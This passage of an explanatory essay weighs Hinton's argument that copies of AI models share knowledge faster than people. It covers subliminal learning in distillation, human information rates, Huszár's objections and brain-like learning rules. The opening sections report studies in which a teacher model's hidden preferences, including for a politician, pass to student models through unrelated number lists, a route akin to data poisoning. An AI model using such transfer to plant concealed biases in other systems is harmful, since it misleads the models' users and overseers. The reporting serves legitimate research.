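Distillation between machines can also transmit traits unrelated to the meaning of the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in April 2026 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls. They then have it continue lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names the owl more often than it did before training.

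In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher. They confirmed the overall effect in Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, although the preference fell for a few animals. The effect was generally larger for politicians. After training on lists from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. Ministral, a French model, showed almost no effect.

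Cloud and colleagues proposed that when a teacher and student begin as the same network, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction, even when the outputs are about something else. Each example has only a small effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored number lists by how much more likely the preference made them. The scores correlated weakly with the effect of a single training step (0.05 to 0.27) but strongly with how far a student had drifted after 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85). Transfer between different models was much weaker.

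In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested in October whether a shared start is necessary. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, and compared each student with control students trained by unbiased teachers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control did. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did. Among the students that exceeded every control, the median increase in probability was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 points for the different ones. In OLMo, another model family, the shares were 86% for the same model and 37% when the starting weights and the training text both differed. A shared start is not necessary, but it helps a great deal when the student is trained only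 on the numbers the teacher output.

A shared starting point mattered much less in on-policy distillation, where Tang and colleagues gave the student soft targets for its own text. The teacher's preference passed to students with different starting weights and training data, and students built from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage. A few hundred texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. Similarly, the speech network in the 2015 paper learned from 3% of its data. People have neither a shared starting point nor soft targets, so they can't teach each other in either of these ways.

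## Is the comparison with human speech a fair one?

Hinton's figure of a hundred bits per sentence measures how hard the words are to predict, not how much a listener learns or does differently afterwards. The figure agrees well with published estimates of unpredictability, but it is much less clear that unpredictability is the right thing to measure.

### How fast people take in information

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English has only about one bit per character, because context gives most letters away. Two neuroscientists, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used his estimate to calculate the rate of an expert typist:

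2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

On the same assumption of 5 bits per word, a talk at a comfortable 160 words per minute conveys about 13 bits per second. In *R255*, the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence uses the same speaking rate but counts 12 bits per word, which gives about 2,000 bits per minute, or 32 per second. His figure is higher only because he assumes listeners can predict less of each word. A 100-bit sentence would have 20 words at 5 bits per word and about eight at 12, so Hinton's figure is reasonable either way.

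A well-known measurement of speech is higher still, at about 39 bits per second. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading versions of the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied each reader's speed in syllables per second by the average information per syllable in that language, which ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. The rates were similar across languages because people spoke faster in those with less information per syllable. However, the only context the researchers allowed for was the preceding syllable in the same word. Listeners also use the rest of the sentence and what they know about the subject, so the true rate is lower, as Zheng and Meister point out.

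Zheng and Meister collected rates for other activities too. A shuffled deck of cards, for example, can be in any of about 2²²⁶ orders, so a person who memorizes the order takes in about 226 bits.

| Activity | Basis | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing random binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
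| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second | 28 to 45 |

The memory contests come closest to measuring learning, because the contestants had to reproduce the material minutes later. But they were champions giving the task their full attention, so an ordinary listener probably retains less. Even if people shared 39 bits per second, machines that shared a trillion would be about 26 billion times faster, which is consistent with Hinton's "billions of times".

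People receive far more than this through their senses. The color-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and some of that might change the brain without the person noticing. Zheng and Meister doubt that it adds up to much. They discuss an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes altered the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, a change that takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits, to describe. This calculation covers only one statistic of what the kittens saw, and Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could be faster than they think. But they know of no convincing account of how it would work.

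Zheng and Meister also suspect that the brain, rather than speech, limits how fast people can communicate. Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing implants to connect brains to computers, partly because Musk considers talking and typing too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through such an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. If they are right, people would share knowledge slowly even with a faster medium than words.

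### Huszár's objection

In May 2023, after Hinton lectured in Cambridge, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár published a criticism of the argument. He accepted that copies can learn in parallel, but pointed out that this helps only if each copy learns enough from each experience. A person told once to say "apples and oranges", never "oranges and apples", can apply the rule immediately. A language model of that time needed many examples before its weights changed enough to produce the same behavior.

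Suppose that each of K copies learns a fraction f of what a person would learn from one lesson. If every copy gets a different lesson and sharing loses nothing, together they learn K × f times as much as one person with one lesson. For 10,000 copies that each learn a ten-thousandth as much,

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

and the copies have gained nothing. They have used 10,000 lessons to learn what the person learned from one. A million copies would be a hundred times ahead of the person, but they would need a million lessons. That is easy to arrange with text from the internet and much harder with conversations or laboratory experiments.

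The example also shows why bits of surprise are a poor measure of teaching. The rule chooses between two orders, so it contains one bit, even if the sentence that states it contains a hundred. But if the listener used to choose the order at random, that one bit determines their next thousand choices, which would have taken a thousand bits to predict. The 2015 paper defines knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and by that definition one short sentence has changed the listener's knowledge for every conversation that mentions both fruits.

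Averaging makes the problem worse. Hinton called it "very democratic" in the excerpt published by CEOInterviews, but if only one copy in 10,000 had the lesson about apples, that copy's weight change enters the average at a ten-thousandth of its original size. Engineers can compensate by raising the learning rate, but only until the steps become so large that training is unstable. Averaging therefore works best for patterns that appear in many copies' data, such as grammar, and worst for something only one copy has seen.

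### Does the objection still hold?

Current chatbots follow a rule like Huszár's as soon as a user types it, and the best models of 2023 could often do so too. Researchers call this in-context learning. The rule stays in the text the model is processing and influences every later word, but the model's weights don't change. The copies therefore have no weight changes to average, and another copy can follow the rule only if it also receives the text. Software can send that text to a million copies at once, but the copies are still sharing the rule through language.

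Learning that changes a model's weights is still less flexible than learning from a prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models generally drew conclusions more flexibly from invented facts when the facts were in the prompt than when the models were trained on them. After training, a model could fail at something as simple as reversing a comparison it had learned. It did better when the researchers had a model work out such conclusions from the prompt and then added them to the training data.

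Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system around a similar idea in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. They tested a model with seven billion weights on questions about short passages, without showing it the passages during the test. Before any training on the passages, it answered 32.7% correctly. Training on a passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, as one would expect from Huszár's objection. They then used trial and error to teach the model to write useful training material for itself, mostly implications of the passage. Training on both the passage and this material raised the score to 47.0%.

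These changes are in the weights, so copies could in principle share them by averaging. The model still needed many examples, but it wrote them itself after a single reading. A machine may therefore make up for learning little from each example by using more computation on each experience. A serious weakness of the method was that the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones. Preventing this forgetting is a central problem in continual learning, the attempt to build models that keep learning without losing what they already know.

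Distillation also changes the weights and can work with few examples, as Tang and colleagues found. But it depends on a teacher that already has the knowledge, so it does not show that a model can learn quickly from new experience.

Huszár's figure of one ten-thousandth was an illustration, but the internet training run described earlier allows a rough estimate of the real fraction. The finished model could store about 260 billion bits and had trained on about a trillion tokens. If its storage was nearly full, it kept about a quarter of a bit per token, or a third of a bit per word. By Zheng and Meister's method, a person who remembered everything they heard would keep about five bits per word, only 15 times as much. By this measure, 10,000 copies would be far ahead of any person. But the estimate treats all bits as equally useful, and Huszár's example depends on one bit that affects a great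 deal of behavior. The estimate supports Hinton on how much copies can memorize, but it doesn't show how well they learn rules from a single experience.

### Backpropagation and the brain

Huszár's other objection is about the learning procedure. Hinton thinks backpropagation may be better than whatever the brain uses, partly because he and others have searched for decades without finding a brain-like procedure that works as well. Huszár replied that failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

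Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with what biologists know about neurons. It sends error signals backward through the network, using the same connection strengths that carried the original signals forward, whereas a connection between two neurons mostly carries signals in one direction. Hinton's early alternative was the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that are either on or off. To adjust a connection, one compares how often its two units are on together in two conditions, when the network is receiving data and when it is running freely:

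change in weight ∝ (how often both are on with data) − (how often both are on without data)

In a Boltzmann machine, each connection needs information only from the two units it joins, which seems much easier for a brain. But this learning method seemed more plausible than backpropagation only "for a while", according to the abstract of the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Geoffrey Hinton Distinguished Lecture on Boltzmann Machines*.

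Another candidate is predictive coding, in which each layer of neurons predicts the activity of a neighboring layer and adjusts itself to reduce the errors. In some versions this gives the same result as backpropagation but takes more computation. Commenters on *Predictive coding has been unified with backpropagation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether the extra computation matters. One thought it made predictive coding an unlikely model of the brain. Another answered that it came from simulating the process on a digital computer, and that purpose-built circuits could settle on an answer about as fast as a signal crosses the network. This informal exchange doesn't establish what brains do, but it illustrates Huszár's point, since a procedure that looks inefficient on a computer might work well on other hardware.

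Brains and language models also learn under different constraints. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 30 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or more than 3,000 for each of those bits, so it doesn't need to store information efficiently. Language models have to store what they learn from vast amounts of text in relatively few weights. Hinton observes that chatbots know more than people despite having far fewer connections. This is good evidence that backpropagation can pack knowledge tightly, but weak evidence about which procedure learns more from one experience, because the brain has never needed to save space in the same way.

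### A different kind of intelligence

Lawrence starts from the same gap in communication as Hinton but doesn't treat it as a measure of which intelligence is better. His argument predates Hinton's warning by six years. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defined an entity's embodiment factor as

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

For a desktop computer, he divided 10 billion operations per second by a billion bits per second and got 10. For a person, he used an estimate that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. Dividing that by about 100 bits per second gives 10¹⁶. The brain estimate is little more than a guess, but it would have to be too high by a factor of a thousand trillion for the two results to match.

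In a lecture at Oxford in May 2023, Lawrence (2023) compared a speaker's 2,000 bits per minute with 60 billion for a computer on a gigabit connection. In slides for a July 2026 talk, Lawrence (2026) raised the computer's figure to 600 billion, 300 million times the rate of speech. The computer's figure is the capacity of its network connection and doesn't measure knowledge.

Lawrence often uses the case of Jean-Dominique Bauby to explain what the gap means for people. Bauby was a French magazine editor who could move only one eyelid after a stroke. He wrote a book by blinking, at about two minutes per word, or six bits per minute. Lawrence thinks everyone has a milder version of this condition. People can communicate only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads, so they choose their words carefully and build detailed models of one another to fill in the rest.

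One of Lawrence's examples comes from the screenwriter Beau Willimon. A man comes home to find his partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, sitting in silence. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favorite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle she bursts into tears because she realizes that he knows. The sound of the kettle contains very little information, but it is enough because they already know so much about each other. Lawrence concludes that a human being is "defined by constraints, not by capabilities", and that it makes little sense to imagine AI as a more intelligent human.

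This is a good reason not to judge a message by its length, but it does not give people an advantage over copies of a model. Two copies have the same weights, so they have even more in common than a couple do, and a short message between them could also convey a lot. Lawrence also argues in his notes for *R255* that a computer cannot understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", because it has no model of human life. That example is out of date, because current chatbots readily explain why the story is sad.

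Hinton's contrast between two kinds of isolation is more useful for judging his argument. According to a summary of one of his talks in Founders at the University of Cambridge's *Community Insights*, machines are closely connected to each other but isolated from the world, while people are connected to the world but isolated from each other. Fast sharing helps machines less when they have little new experience to share. The real-world agents that Hinton described to Mitchell would have both kinds of connection.
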